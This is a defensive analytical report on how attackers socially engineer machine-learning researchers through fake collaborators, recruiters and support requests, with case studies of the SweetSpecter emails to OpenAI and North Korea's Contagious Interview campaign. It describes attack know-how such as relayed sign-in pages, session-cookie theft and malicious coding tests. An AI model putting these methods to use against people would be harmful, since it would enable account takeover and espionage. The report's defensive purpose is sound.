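# Social engineering of machine-learning researchers: pretexts built on academic and open-source norms

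## What is a pretext, and why does research culture supply good ones?

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving an outsider access, information or approval that the outsider should not have. When the targets are machine-learning researchers, it often arrives as an ordinary professional message, such as a recruiter's note about a job, a postdoc's request for comments on a draft, or a stranger's offer of a fix to an open-source library. Researchers get genuine messages like these all the time, but others come from criminals or from groups that analysts call state-aligned. That label means that a group's activity fits a government's interests, which does not prove that the government directs it.

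A pretext is a false story that gives a stranger a believable reason to make contact and ask for something. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre tied to the American non-profit MITRE, defines pretexting as "dialogue leveraging invented scenario". The lure is the item that the target has to open, run or sign in to, such as a file, a link, a repository or a video call. The persona is the identity behind the message, invented or impersonated, with the profiles and history that make it look real. *Establish Accounts*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attacker techniques, ATT&CK, lists public information, an online presence, a history and suitable affiliations as parts of a persona, which may be built on one site or across several.

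Spear phishing means deceptive messages written for a few chosen people. MITRE ATT&CK's *Phishing* (2020) also includes messages aimed at one company or industry. Bulk phishing isn't tailored to its recipients, even when it uses the name of an AI product. In June 2026, Microsoft described a campaign under ChatGPT's name that sent up to 100,000 emails in a day, and another under Claude's name aimed at people in more than 2,000 organisations. Those emails threatened to downgrade or restrict the recipient's account, a pretext that requires no knowledge of the recipient's work.

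### The five stages of an approach

An approach has five stages: reconnaissance, first contact, rapport, request and compromise. Here is an invented case.

An attacker who wants an AI company's training code begins reconnaissance with the author list of one of the company's papers. The third author, Mara, has her work address in a footnote, a personal site that lists her talks, and a public code repository. The attacker emails her as "Dr Lindqvist", a persona with a postdoc's profile at a real university, and asks a good question about an appendix. To build rapport, Lindqvist corresponds with her for three weeks, finds a real slip in one of her proofs, and asks for nothing in return. Lindqvist then asks her to comment on a draft before a deadline. The draft is the pretext, and the link to its shared folder is the lure. The link opens a sign-in page that relays Mara's login to the real service,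 and within seconds the attacker is signed in as Mara.

Nothing before the request is malicious in itself. For three weeks Mara's mail filter has no malicious link or file to catch, and by the end her correspondent has done her a favour. The preparation is also standard. According to MITRE ATT&CK, attackers typically research the victim and buy what they need, such as email domains, before impersonating someone. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists public AI services among the tools for this research, since a chatbot can gather information about the business relationships that make a pretext plausible.

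Attackers do not always follow this sequence. Some skip rapport and make the request in their first message. Others never send a lure because they only want a good answer. MITRE ATT&CK's *Phishing for Information* covers the written form of this approach. Intelligence officers call the conversational form elicitation, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes as seemingly innocent talk designed to draw details from someone who does not know they are a target. The study, for the American research institute RAND, rests largely on the judgement of 20 experts in AI and security.

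### How the compromise works

A remote access trojan, or RAT, is malware that lets an outsider control a computer, watch its screen and copy its files. The target usually has to run the malware, which is hidden inside something that looks useful, and the attacker then has the target's permissions. SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, tried to plant one on OpenAI employees' computers in 2024.

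An attacker can steal a sign-in without malware. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password alone is not enough. After a successful sign-in, however, the service gives the browser a session cookie, a token that spares the user from signing in again at every click. Anyone who holds the cookie can act as the user, and the second factor does not help because, as MITRE ATT&CK's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* explains, the session has already passed the check. Cookies often stay valid for a long time. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Steal Web Session Cookie* (2019), attackers can read them from the disk or the browser's memory, so someone with a RAT on the laptop can also collect them.

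Adversary-in-the-middle phishing steals a session cookie without compromising the target's laptop. The attacker sets up a fake sign-in page that relays everything the target types, including the second factor, to the real service. When the service issues a cookie, the relay keeps a copy. MITRE ATT&CK's *Adversary-in-the-Middle* (2020) lists a downloadable tool, evilginx2, that captures both passwords and cookies. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) analyzes a working kit for Microsoft 365 accounts that used web addresses with financial, recruiting and document themes. The kit displayed the logo of the visitor's employer and rejected personal email addresses. Hardware security keys stop the relay because they tie the sign-in to the real web address, but they do not stop malware from copying a cookie off the machine.

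Version 20 of the catalogue, which MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October 2026, is the current one. These are the entries to look up:

| What the attacker does | ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|
| Builds a persona | Establish Accounts (T1585) |
| Poses as a trusted person or organisation | Impersonation (T1684.001), under Social Engineering (T1684) |
| Sends a lure to a chosen person | Phishing (T1566); for social media and personal webmail, its sub-entry Spearphishing via Service |
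| Asks for answers or passwords only | Phishing for Information |
| Gets the target to run or install something, such as a RAT | User Execution |
| Relays a sign-in | Adversary-in-the-Middle (T1557) |
| Takes a session cookie and uses it | Steal Web Session Cookie (T1539), then Web Session Cookie under Use Alternate Authentication Material |

### What one researcher's account or laptop is worth

An attacker's most immediate gain is credentials. AI developers keep research material in many places, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a single set of credentials may open several of them. A laptop may hold local copies of code, notebooks, chat logs and draft papers. Code often contains further credentials. They cite an earlier RAND figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub include an unprotected secret. A newer problem is that an internal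 coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show users code from repositories they are not allowed to open. An attacker signed in as one of those users gets the same suggestions.

In May 2026, an attack that reached two employees' devices led to a company-wide clean-up at OpenAI. The attackers used no pretext, and the malware came in through a poisoned version of TanStack, a common open-source library. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers accessed a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could reach, and stole some credentials from those repositories. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace the certificates and ask all its Mac users to update their apps. It found no theft of intellectual property and no further intrusion.

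Unpublished methods may be worth more than code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some of these ideas fit into a few lines of pseudocode or a short conversation, which makes them far easier to steal than a model. A thief can reuse a training method in every later model, but needs the chips, data and engineers to apply it, or a buyer who has them.

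Model weights are the learned parameters of a trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model immediately. In 2024, RAND called them the crown jewels of an AI organisation. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers rather than on researchers' laptops, so an attacker who compromises a laptop may still have to find credentials with wider permissions and reach the systems that store or serve the model. Each of those steps can fail or set off an alarm, so an attacker can compromise a researcher without getting the weights.

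### What each research norm gives an attacker

MITRE ATT&CK's *Social Engineering* (2026) describes attackers who use recruiting, email and collaboration tools to make a malicious request look routine. Routine requests from strangers are unusually common in research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a culture of openness makes researchers more receptive to anything framed as professional interest, and that AI systems are so complicated that almost any technical question seems plausible. Remote workers also can't simply ask a colleague across the room whether they sent an email. The experts in the study rated social engineering as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with limited expertise, a few days and $1,000, though this rating doesn't measure how often such attacks occur.

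Papers carry names, employers and email addresses so that readers can ask about the work. An attacker can use the same details to choose a target, a topic to write about and a co-author to impersonate. The attacker's email is hard to tell from a genuine reader's, which would come to the same address and mention the same paper. Names that are meant to stay hidden can also leak. In November 2025 someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the platform that many AI conferences use for peer review, and collected the names of anonymous authors and reviewers, according to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR's programme chairs began receiving reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment immediately after the names came out. An attacker with such a list would also know whose paper each reviewer was reading.

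Academics often reply to strangers. In *What Happens Before?* (2015), Milkman, Akinola and Chugh emailed more than 6,500 professors at 259 American universities, posing as students who wanted to discuss research before applying for a doctorate. Sixty-seven per cent of the emails got a reply within a week. The study was about discrimination, its subjects were not company researchers, and replying to an email is a much smaller step than opening a file, but the result shows that an invented student can often make first contact. A prestigious affiliation seems to help. *Academics far more likely to reply to elite university students* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports an experiment in which academics in China replied significantly more often to students at elite universities. An attacker can claim any university, and the lack of a public record need not look suspicious, because real students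 at the start of their careers have little record either.

Reviewing unpublished work means opening documents that nobody else has seen. This helps an attacker, because the target cannot search for the paper to see whether it exists, and confidentiality discourages showing it to a colleague. The same is true of a real manuscript, so neither obstacle distinguishes a fake. A university email address does not prove that the sender is genuine either. OpenReview's staff found 94 fake identities among thousands of reviewer profiles from AI conferences in 2024 and 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (2025). All but two used verified addresses at reputable universities. The impostors wanted favourable reviews for their own papers and were not trying to break into anything, but they passed the check that many researchers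 rely on when a stranger writes.

Researchers run other people's code to reproduce results. An attacker who exploits this habit does not need a software flaw, because the target runs the program willingly, often on a machine that holds credentials. Odd behaviour does not stand out, because legitimate research code also tends to come with long lists of dependencies, installation scripts and warnings that everyone ignores. The safe way to run such code is in a disposable environment, an isolated machine or container that holds no credentials and that the user deletes afterwards, but setting one up can seem like too much work for a quick look at a repository.

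Because researchers change jobs often, an unexpected message from a recruiter seems normal, as do the calls, documents and coding tests that follow. An employee who is thinking of leaving will probably not ask the employer's security team about the message, and may well answer from a personal account. MITRE ATT&CK notes that social media and personal webmail are likely to have laxer security than a company's own systems. Genuine recruiters use those channels too, because candidates want discretion.

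An invitation to speak, with expenses paid, gives a stranger a reason to ask a researcher for a passport scan, bank details or a login to a booking site, and perhaps to spend a few hours with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include sham conference invitations among the ruses that well-resourced intelligence services might use to gather information. The recipient has little evidence for telling a sham invitation from a real one, because a real workshop in its first year also has a new website and unknown organisers, and its finance office will ask for the same bank details.

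Most public open-source projects let strangers submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes or publish releases, then has to read it. An attacker can therefore get the attention of a person with valuable permissions without an introduction, and can build rapport by fixing small bugs. The attacker may gain access to the project's build automation, the programs that test, package and release its code, which often have access to secret keys. Maintainers cannot treat a new account, a pseudonym and a modest first fix as warning signs, because many good contributors start that way.

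## Which state campaigns are known to have targeted AI company staff?

The best-documented attempt to reach an AI developer through its staff is a small batch of emails sent to OpenAI employees in May 2024. The senders, a group that analysts call SweetSpecter, posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. Proofpoint, an American email security company, described the emails within days, and OpenAI disclosed five months later that its staff were targets. Public reports between 2023 and December 2026 describe a few other approaches to AI company staff, mostly in person or through job applications, but with much less evidence. No one has publicly confirmed that an outsider in any of these cases deceived an employee and got into a company's systems.

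### The SweetSpecter emails

The sender wrote from a free email account, claimed to have run into errors while using ChatGPT, and attached a zip file called "some problems". According to Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024), the sender asked the recipient to help with questions about the errors or forward them to the right technical staff. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* treats this interest in "technical personnel" as one sign that the attackers wanted non-public information about generative AI. Because the recipient could forward the email, the attackers did not need to know which engineer to write to, and an engineer who got the file from a colleague would have had less reason to distrust it.

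Proofpoint counted fewer than ten apparent targets, and public information tied all of them to one leading American AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) noted that Proofpoint did not name it. Proofpoint also said the campaign targeted organisations in academia, private industry and government, which is hard to reconcile with a single employer unless some of the targets held other posts. The organisation was almost certainly OpenAI, because OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a campaign with the same file name, malware and month, and credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email.

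Since November 2023, Proofpoint had seen only a handful of campaigns with this malware, against targets that included a telecommunications company, a media organisation and a South Asian government body. Almost all the recipients' email addresses in these campaigns appeared to be public, so the attackers probably needed little more than a web search to find them. The attackers also made their request in the first email, without building rapport beforehand.

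The zip file held a Windows shortcut. Anyone who clicked on it would have seen a decoy Word document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages. This was what the email had promised, so nothing would have seemed wrong while the shortcut installed a remote access trojan called SugarGh0st in the background. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, had analysed SugarGh0st six months earlier and found that an operator could use it to record keystrokes, take screenshots, watch through the camera, copy files and then wipe the computer's event logs.

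Proofpoint did not consider the malware or its delivery method technically sophisticated. The campaign stood out for its choice of recipients, and Axios described phishing campaigns this precise and limited as rare.

The pretext was a customer support request, which relied on a company's wish to hear about faults in its product. An error report gave the sender a natural reason to attach a file. The closest parallel in research is a bug report to an open-source project, which also tends to include logs that somebody has to open. The best-documented case at an AI developer is therefore poor evidence that attackers exploit peer review, collaboration or conference invitations. The evidence for those pretexts comes mostly from attacks on other targets, although Cisco Talos found conference-themed decoys in other SugarGh0st samples.

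This difference also affects defence. A company can tell its staff to forward every stranger's product question to a help desk, where somebody can open attachments safely. This barely inconveniences genuine customers, but researchers have no equivalent place to send questions about a paper's appendix.

### How OpenAI found out, and what stopped the emails

OpenAI learned of the campaign in May 2024 from an outside source, which it calls credible but does not name. The source's security team had seen SweetSpecter sending malicious attachments to OpenAI employees. OpenAI then contacted the employees it believed were targets and found that its existing security controls had kept the emails out of their corporate mailboxes.

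OpenAI has not explained which controls did this, but its account suggests that they worked before anyone there knew who was writing. A mail filter can stop a suspicious attachment without anybody recognising that one group is writing to a few chosen employees. An email security company has a better chance of recognising this because it sees the mail of many organisations.

OpenAI reports that the attackers sent the emails to employees' personal accounts as well as their corporate ones, but its specific finding that the emails never arrived covers only the corporate accounts. It has not said how many personal accounts received the emails, whether the mail providers blocked them, or whether anyone opened the file. In the same document, OpenAI calls the whole episode a set of "failed attempts to compromise employee accounts" and says in the summary that its own systems blocked the emails before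 they reached employee inboxes, though those systems would not normally filter personal webmail.

OpenAI probably also asked the employees about their personal accounts and found no infection, but it has not published that finding. An infected home computer could have given the attackers private correspondence and, if the employee also used it for work, perhaps a session cookie for an OpenAI service. No one has reported that the campaign succeeded, but the evidence that it failed is much stronger for work accounts than for personal ones.

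### Who sent the emails?

"Chinese hackers" can mean people who speak Chinese, work from China, or take direction from the Chinese government. Most published evidence about SweetSpecter concerns language.

Cisco Talos first described SugarGh0st in November 2023, in attacks that appeared to target Uzbekistan's foreign ministry and people in South Korea. Talos judged with low confidence that the operators spoke Chinese. Two of the decoy documents had names in simplified Chinese in their "last edited by" field. SugarGh0st was a customised version of Gh0st RAT, an older tool popular with Chinese-speaking groups, and the Uzbek ministry fitted the known interests of Chinese intelligence. Each clue is weak by itself. Anyone can put a false name in a document's properties, and Gh0st RAT's source code has been public since 2008.

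In June 2024 Cisco Talos raised its confidence to medium after finding more samples, including one with further language traces, and decoys that pointed to ministries and embassies in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Europe. It named the operators SneakyChef.

The link between these earlier attacks and the OpenAI emails is stronger than the link to China. Proofpoint found that the shortcut file was nearly identical to ones from the 2023 attacks, including the false timestamps. A copycat could have reproduced it, since researchers had already published those files. But the web address the malware contacted had also briefly shared a server with an address from the earlier attacks, which is harder to explain as imitation.

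Proofpoint confirmed the Chinese-language traces in earlier campaigns but had no other intelligence to strengthen the attribution. It calls the group UNK_SweetSpecter, using the "UNK" prefix for clusters of activity it has not observed enough to give a permanent number. Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, because they wrote to AI experts, mentioned a specific AI tool and asked for technical staff. It would not attribute the campaigns to a specific state objective with high confidence.

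Proofpoint offered a possible motive. On 8 May 2024, Reuters reported that the American government was moving to limit Chinese access to generative AI, and Proofpoint suggested that groups aligned with China might respond by targeting people who had such access. Proofpoint first observed the malicious file on the same day, but the news story probably did not prompt the attack, because the web address that the malware used dated from March, according to Cisco Talos. The attackers may well have been following American policy for months.

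OpenAI described SweetSpecter as a suspected China-based adversary, a claim about the group's location and not only its language, but published no technical evidence for it. OpenAI also banned ChatGPT accounts that it thought likely belonged to the group, based on an assessment from an unnamed source.

The three organisations that pointed towards China did not work independently, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. Proofpoint built on the first Talos analysis, OpenAI used Proofpoint's material, and both Proofpoint and Talos thanked the same security team at Yahoo for its help. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, noted that China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks. "State-aligned" is a reasonable label for SweetSpecter because its targets fit Chinese interests,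 but nobody has published evidence that a Chinese agency ordered or paid for the emails.

### Other approaches to AI company staff

No public register of such attempts exists, so any list probably has gaps. The cases below are supported by very different kinds of evidence, and several became public through newspaper reports based on anonymous sources.

One target was an engineer in Google's AI division. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of a New York Times investigation, recounts how a woman approached him at a New York gym in 2026. She told him that her home town was a small place in California, not far from his own, and later invited him to lunch close to his hotel. He became suspicious and reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the Times. There is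 no report that he gave anything away. The case is believable but hard to check, because the article identifies no sponsor for the woman and gives no public evidence for the security team's conclusion.

If the team was right, the home-town story was the pretext, and somebody had probably looked into the engineer's background first. The approach also resembles what Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, described in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). O'Neill, who was talking about executives, said that such an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets. It may begin at a conference, over drinks, through a business introduction or on a dating app. His warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets.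 A new acquaintance may do one or two of these things innocently.

Anthropic wrote in a filing before its stock-market listing in November 2026 that people seeking employment under false identities had targeted it and that it expected this to continue, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Such applicants have to deceive recruiters and interviewers. The quoted statement gives no number of applicants and no country. It also does not establish whether any of them were hired or what their motive was, since someone with a false identity may simply want the salary.

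A much more prominent allegation concerns Nvidia, which is best known for AI chips but also develops models. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang admitted in November 2026 to an affair with a woman whom American officials believe China's Ministry of State Security had recruited. Ma cites reports that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but does not think the affair compromised company secrets. Huang told leaders of House committees that he did not believe she was a spy, and China's foreign ministry called the allegation unsubstantiated, according to IANS. Even if the officials are right, a relationship with a chief executive is very different from an email to a researcher.

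Two criminal cases often appear in the same news stories, but both involve insiders. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to IANS, the Justice Department said that he took over 2,000 pages of confidential material on the infrastructure behind Google's AI, and that he did so to benefit China. Prosecutors also accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. Ma reports that the Justice Department alleged he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. The published accounts do not describe an outsider tricking either engineer with a false story.

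Other incidents fall outside the question. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reported that the group TA419 posed as an Anthropic employee, among others, but to steal the logins of AI policy experts. Constantin mentions a Russian who faces charges of stalking staff at Palantir, a data-analysis company. The TanStack attack on OpenAI involved no pretext.

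Criminals have also targeted AI staff for quick money. In 2023 and 2024, they took over several OpenAI employees' accounts on the social network X and used them to advertise a fake cryptocurrency. They wanted to reach the employees' followers and had no evident interest in OpenAI's research. Their posts exposed the break-ins immediately, whereas an espionage group would have good reason to keep its access hidden.

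### Why companies report some attempts and not others

These cases became public because a security vendor published an analysis, a company made a stock-market disclosure, an employee talked to a newspaper or a prosecutor filed charges. Without one of these, an attempt usually stays private, whether or not it worked.

Security vendors are most likely to publish attacks they can document. Malware leaves a file that researchers can take apart, compare with older samples and turn into a detection rule for customers. Proofpoint published such rules with its account of SweetSpecter, and presented the case as a lesson for companies that might not think of themselves as targets. Unusual cases also bring vendors publicity. A stranger's clever question at a poster session or a video call with a fake investor leaves no file to analyze. Public reports therefore probably overstate malware's share of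 the approaches researchers encounter.

Vendors also have reason to leave out names, because many of the targets they report on are current or potential customers who expect discretion. As a result, the May 2024 analysis of the SweetSpecter case did not name the American AI organisation that was attacked. OpenAI identified itself as the target in October.

Blocked attacks are the easiest for a developer to disclose. OpenAI could present the SweetSpecter attack as a success for its filters and its cooperation with other companies. Disclosing a successful attack would worry customers and investors, might interfere with an investigation, and could show the attackers how the company noticed them. Laws and contracts require some disclosures, but a failed email to one engineer is unlikely to qualify. Even a company that wants to be open may have to choose between warning others and protecting the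 privacy of an employee who clicked on something or accepted a lunch invitation.

AI developers' threat reports mainly cover misuse of their models. Anthropic (2026) presents "some" of the cyber operations its team disrupted over six months. The seven areas of harm that CyberScoop lists from that report include influence operations, fraud and weapons development, but not attempts on Anthropic's own staff. According to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, the company gave no overall figures for the scale of misuse. SweetSpecter probably appears in OpenAI's report because the group had ChatGPT accounts as well as targets at the company. A group that wrote to the same employees but never used ChatGPT would not obviously have belonged in the report.

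Reports may also omit victims' names. In November 2025 Anthropic described intrusions in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, but it did not identify the victims (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Outsiders cannot use such reports to count attacks on AI developers.

Companies never learn of some attempts, because security staff can't see an employee's private webmail or hear a conversation in a gym. They depend on the employee to notice that something is wrong and report it, which is hard for someone who enjoyed the conversation. Google's security team heard about the woman at the gym because the engineer became suspicious, and might not have heard if the woman had been more convincing.

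The record is more systematic for American defence contractors. Those with security clearances must report suspicious contacts, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency publishes totals. According to IANS, the agency identified roughly 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology from cleared companies and universities, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell by almost a third, from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. Even a good reporting system does not measure attempts directly. AI developers have no comparable public count, and the agency's figures cannot substitute for one because they cover the defence industry as a whole.

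AI companies appear to see more incidents than they publish. A member of Google's security team told the New York Times that suspected honey-trap incidents, in which a spy uses romance or sex to gain access, had nearly doubled in a year. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The Google estimate has no published starting figure, so the rise could be from two incidents or from two hundred. Suspected incidents can also increase because employees who have just been warned about spies report strangers they would once have forgotten.

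The small number of public cases is therefore consistent with either few or many attempts. Finding only SweetSpecter in the public reports mostly reflects how rarely anyone publishes, so it is weak evidence that phishing of AI staff is rare. Nor does the fact that companies have reasons to stay silent prove that many successful attacks have gone unreported.

### How AI developers came to plan for social engineering

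Because few cases are known, AI developers have planned largely around what attackers could do. The standard reference is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024, the same month as the SweetSpecter emails. It included deceiving or recruiting people, as well as breaking into software, among the ways to steal a model's weights. The report therefore covered social engineering before OpenAI disclosed, that October, that someone had tried it on its staff.

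That study focused on protecting model weights and treated employees mainly as a possible route to them. RAND's 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers research ideas, so a researcher with no access to the weights also counts as a target. This gives attackers many more useful people to contact and makes approaches that use no malware more important.

RAND's work also gave the industry a common five-level scale for security. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three, and described their systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*. The rating covers a company's security as a whole, so it can't be used to predict how often an engineer would open a stranger's attachment. It does suggest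 that an attacker with a state's resources who gets past one employee may face too few further obstacles.

The companies are now hiring people who know espionage. Ma cites workforce data showing that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before. Both companies were growing fast, so fear of spies does not fully explain the numbers. OpenAI has also separated visitor meeting rooms from staff meeting rooms, with different access rules for each area, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, as Constantin reports.

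According to IANS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google issued guidance in 2026 on how staff should behave outside the office, ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars, and some companies discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. Researchers who avoid strangers lose much of the reason to attend a conference. Avoiding them in person also would not have stopped an email from someone posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem.

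## How do fake recruiters get engineers to run their code?

Fake recruiters invite an engineer to a job interview and make running a program look like part of it. North Korean operators have done this on a large scale in a campaign that security companies call Contagious Interview and several governments call WaterPlum. The public evidence for this campaign is much better than for the SweetSpecter emails, because police have examined victims' computers and traced some of the stolen money. Most of the evidence concerns web and cryptocurrency developers, though, and no public report identifies a machine-learning researcher among the victims.

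### From Operation Dream Job to Contagious Interview

North Korean groups used false job offers for espionage before they used them on freelance programmers. *North Korean Threat Actors Target European Drone Makers*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes Operation Dream Job as a long series of attacks meant to steal proprietary information and manufacturing know-how. In a 2025 round, the Lazarus Group, which North Korea's government allegedly sponsors, reportedly offered employees of at least three European drone makers prominent jobs at defence and aerospace firms. It sent the job descriptions as PDF files that carried malware.

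*North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) traces similar fake-recruiter campaigns against defence workers back to 2020. In 2022 Google warned that fake recruiters claiming to represent Disney, Google and Oracle had emailed 250 people at ten media, web-hosting, domain-registration and software companies.

Contagious Interview has run since at least 2022, according to The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026). Its attackers ask targets to run code and usually go after the targets' own cryptocurrency first, whereas the Dream Job attackers had targets open a document and mainly wanted their employers' designs. Asking targets to run code, the newer approach, suits software engineers, who may distrust an unexpected attachment but expect to run somebody else's project when they apply for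 a job.

### The five stages of a false interview

Fake recruiters start with an employer that a candidate would like to work for. *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026) quotes investigators who found that the hackers often impersonate real companies in AI, cryptocurrency or NFTs (tradable digital certificates of ownership), and have also used recruiting services. In other cases, attackers invent the company. In September 2026, developers of the programming language Rust warned that maintainers were receiving job offers from companies with newly made profiles and plausible LinkedIn pages, though it is unclear who made the profiles.

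A candidate can check a recruiter who impersonates a real company by contacting that company through its public website, but has nobody independent to ask about an invented start-up. The start-up's short history is weak evidence that it is fake, because many real AI start-ups are a few months old, with a bare website and a few staff who have just changed their job titles. Fake recruiters can also find candidates easily, because people use LinkedIn profiles and freelance portfolios to show strangers what they can do and who employs them.

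Fake recruiters first contact engineers through LinkedIn and other social media, gig-work sites and freelance portals, according to Greig. Unexpected messages from recruiters are routine on these sites. Filters kept SweetSpecter's attachments out of OpenAI's corporate mailboxes, but LinkedIn messages don't pass through an employer's mail filter.

A fake recruiter can use an interview to build trust in an afternoon, because the candidate arrives wanting to please. Mara's invented correspondent needed three weeks of good questions to get a similar result. Interviewers are expected to set tasks and candidates to complete them, so a candidate who objects to an instruction risks looking difficult or, worse for an engineer, unable to carry it out.

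The fake recruiter then makes a request, often a coding test. As in the real take-home tests that are a normal part of software hiring, the candidate has to download a small project, get it running, and fix or extend it. Mimura (2026), in *National Police Agency Details WaterPlum and North Korean IT Workers* (in Japanese), reports that the attackers got candidates to run malicious code and packages from npm, the public registry of JavaScript components. A candidate can read the visible project carefully and still miss malicious code in a component the project loads.

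Attackers can stage a technical fault instead of setting a test. *North Korea's job interview scam runs both ways* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they use technical difficulties or supposed interview requirements to persuade people to run malicious code, install malware or type their passwords into a false page. Many remote workers have had a camera or microphone fail just before a call and clicked through whatever was offered as a fix. The candidate has perhaps a minute to decide while the interviewer waits, and an engineer who would inspect a repository patiently over a weekend may be much less careful then.

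Running the code can compromise a device without any visible sign. Greig reports that the attackers typically installed programs that collect passwords and other data, along with remote management tools that maintained their access. Japanese police found variants of five malware families on victims' devices, including BeaverTail, InvisibleFerret and OtterCookie. The Hacker News adds that the group uses its first foothold to deliver remote access trojans. The test project may still appear to work. If the recruiter stops replying, the candidate can take it for an ordinary rejection, because real employers often do the same.

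### Why victims have reason to stay quiet

Because job hunting is private, candidates are reluctant to check an offer with colleagues, and they may also be slow to report an attack. An employee who becomes suspicious after the interview has to admit to the employer's security team that they ran a stranger's program and that they were interviewing elsewhere. If they used a work laptop, they may also have broken a company rule. Many people in that position would delete the project and change a few passwords instead of reporting it.

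Freelancers and people between jobs have no employer's security team to call. A freelancer may have credentials for several clients on one machine, and has to choose between warning them all and keeping their business.

Nobody has published figures on how long victims wait to report, so the argument that they delay rests on these incentives. The harm from waiting is clearer. Stolen passwords and session cookies keep working until they expire or someone revokes them, even if the victim deletes the test project. A remote management tool may also remain elsewhere on the machine. A company can shorten the wait by promising that its security team will not tell managers why an employee was talking to a recruiter. Employees need to trust that promise before an incident, since few will test it for the first time when their job is at stake.

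### What the September 2026 advisory counted

On 18 September 2026, agencies from Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany published a joint advisory, *North Korean "WaterPlum," commonly referred to as "Contagious Interview," cyber actor group targeting IT professionals*. gHale (2026), in *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor*, names seven issuing agencies, including Japan's National Police Agency, the FBI, and Germany's foreign and domestic intelligence services.

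The agencies found that between December 2025 and July 2026 the group infected more than 30,000 devices in over 100 countries. It took funds or account credentials from more than 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets and stole at least $10.71 million.

The numbers measure different things. Japan's National Police Agency (2026), in its notice *North Korean Cyber Attack Group "WaterPlum" and North Korean IT Workers*, says the findings come from private companies and from investigation and analysis by its special cyber unit and prefectural police. The notice does not explain how the devices were counted, and Mimura presents the 30,000 as an estimate. That estimate is also of machines rather than people. One developer may own several, and security researchers sometimes infect a machine on purpose to study the malware.

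The money figure probably has a firmer basis, because most cryptocurrencies record transfers publicly. According to Mimura, police found that cryptocurrency worth at least 1.7 billion yen had gone to wallets the group controlled. That equals $10.71 million at about 159 yen to the dollar, so the two figures are probably the same sum in two currencies. Any wallets that police have not linked to the group would add to the total. Starks describes the money as going to North Korea, but a transfer to a wallet the group controls does not show who eventually spent it.

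The 7,000 affected wallets include some from which the attackers took only credentials, not funds. The theft averages about $360 per infected device, and there were more than four infected devices for every affected wallet. Most infections therefore seem to have produced no cryptocurrency, so the main remaining value of many thousands of machines to the attackers is whatever else is on them, including access to an employer.

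Greig also mentions a similar campaign that incident responders uncovered in April 2026. The attackers used the same malware and fake recruiters on LinkedIn, and stole up to $12 million, mostly from the same kind of victim. The two investigations may have counted some of the same thefts, so adding their totals could exaggerate the losses.

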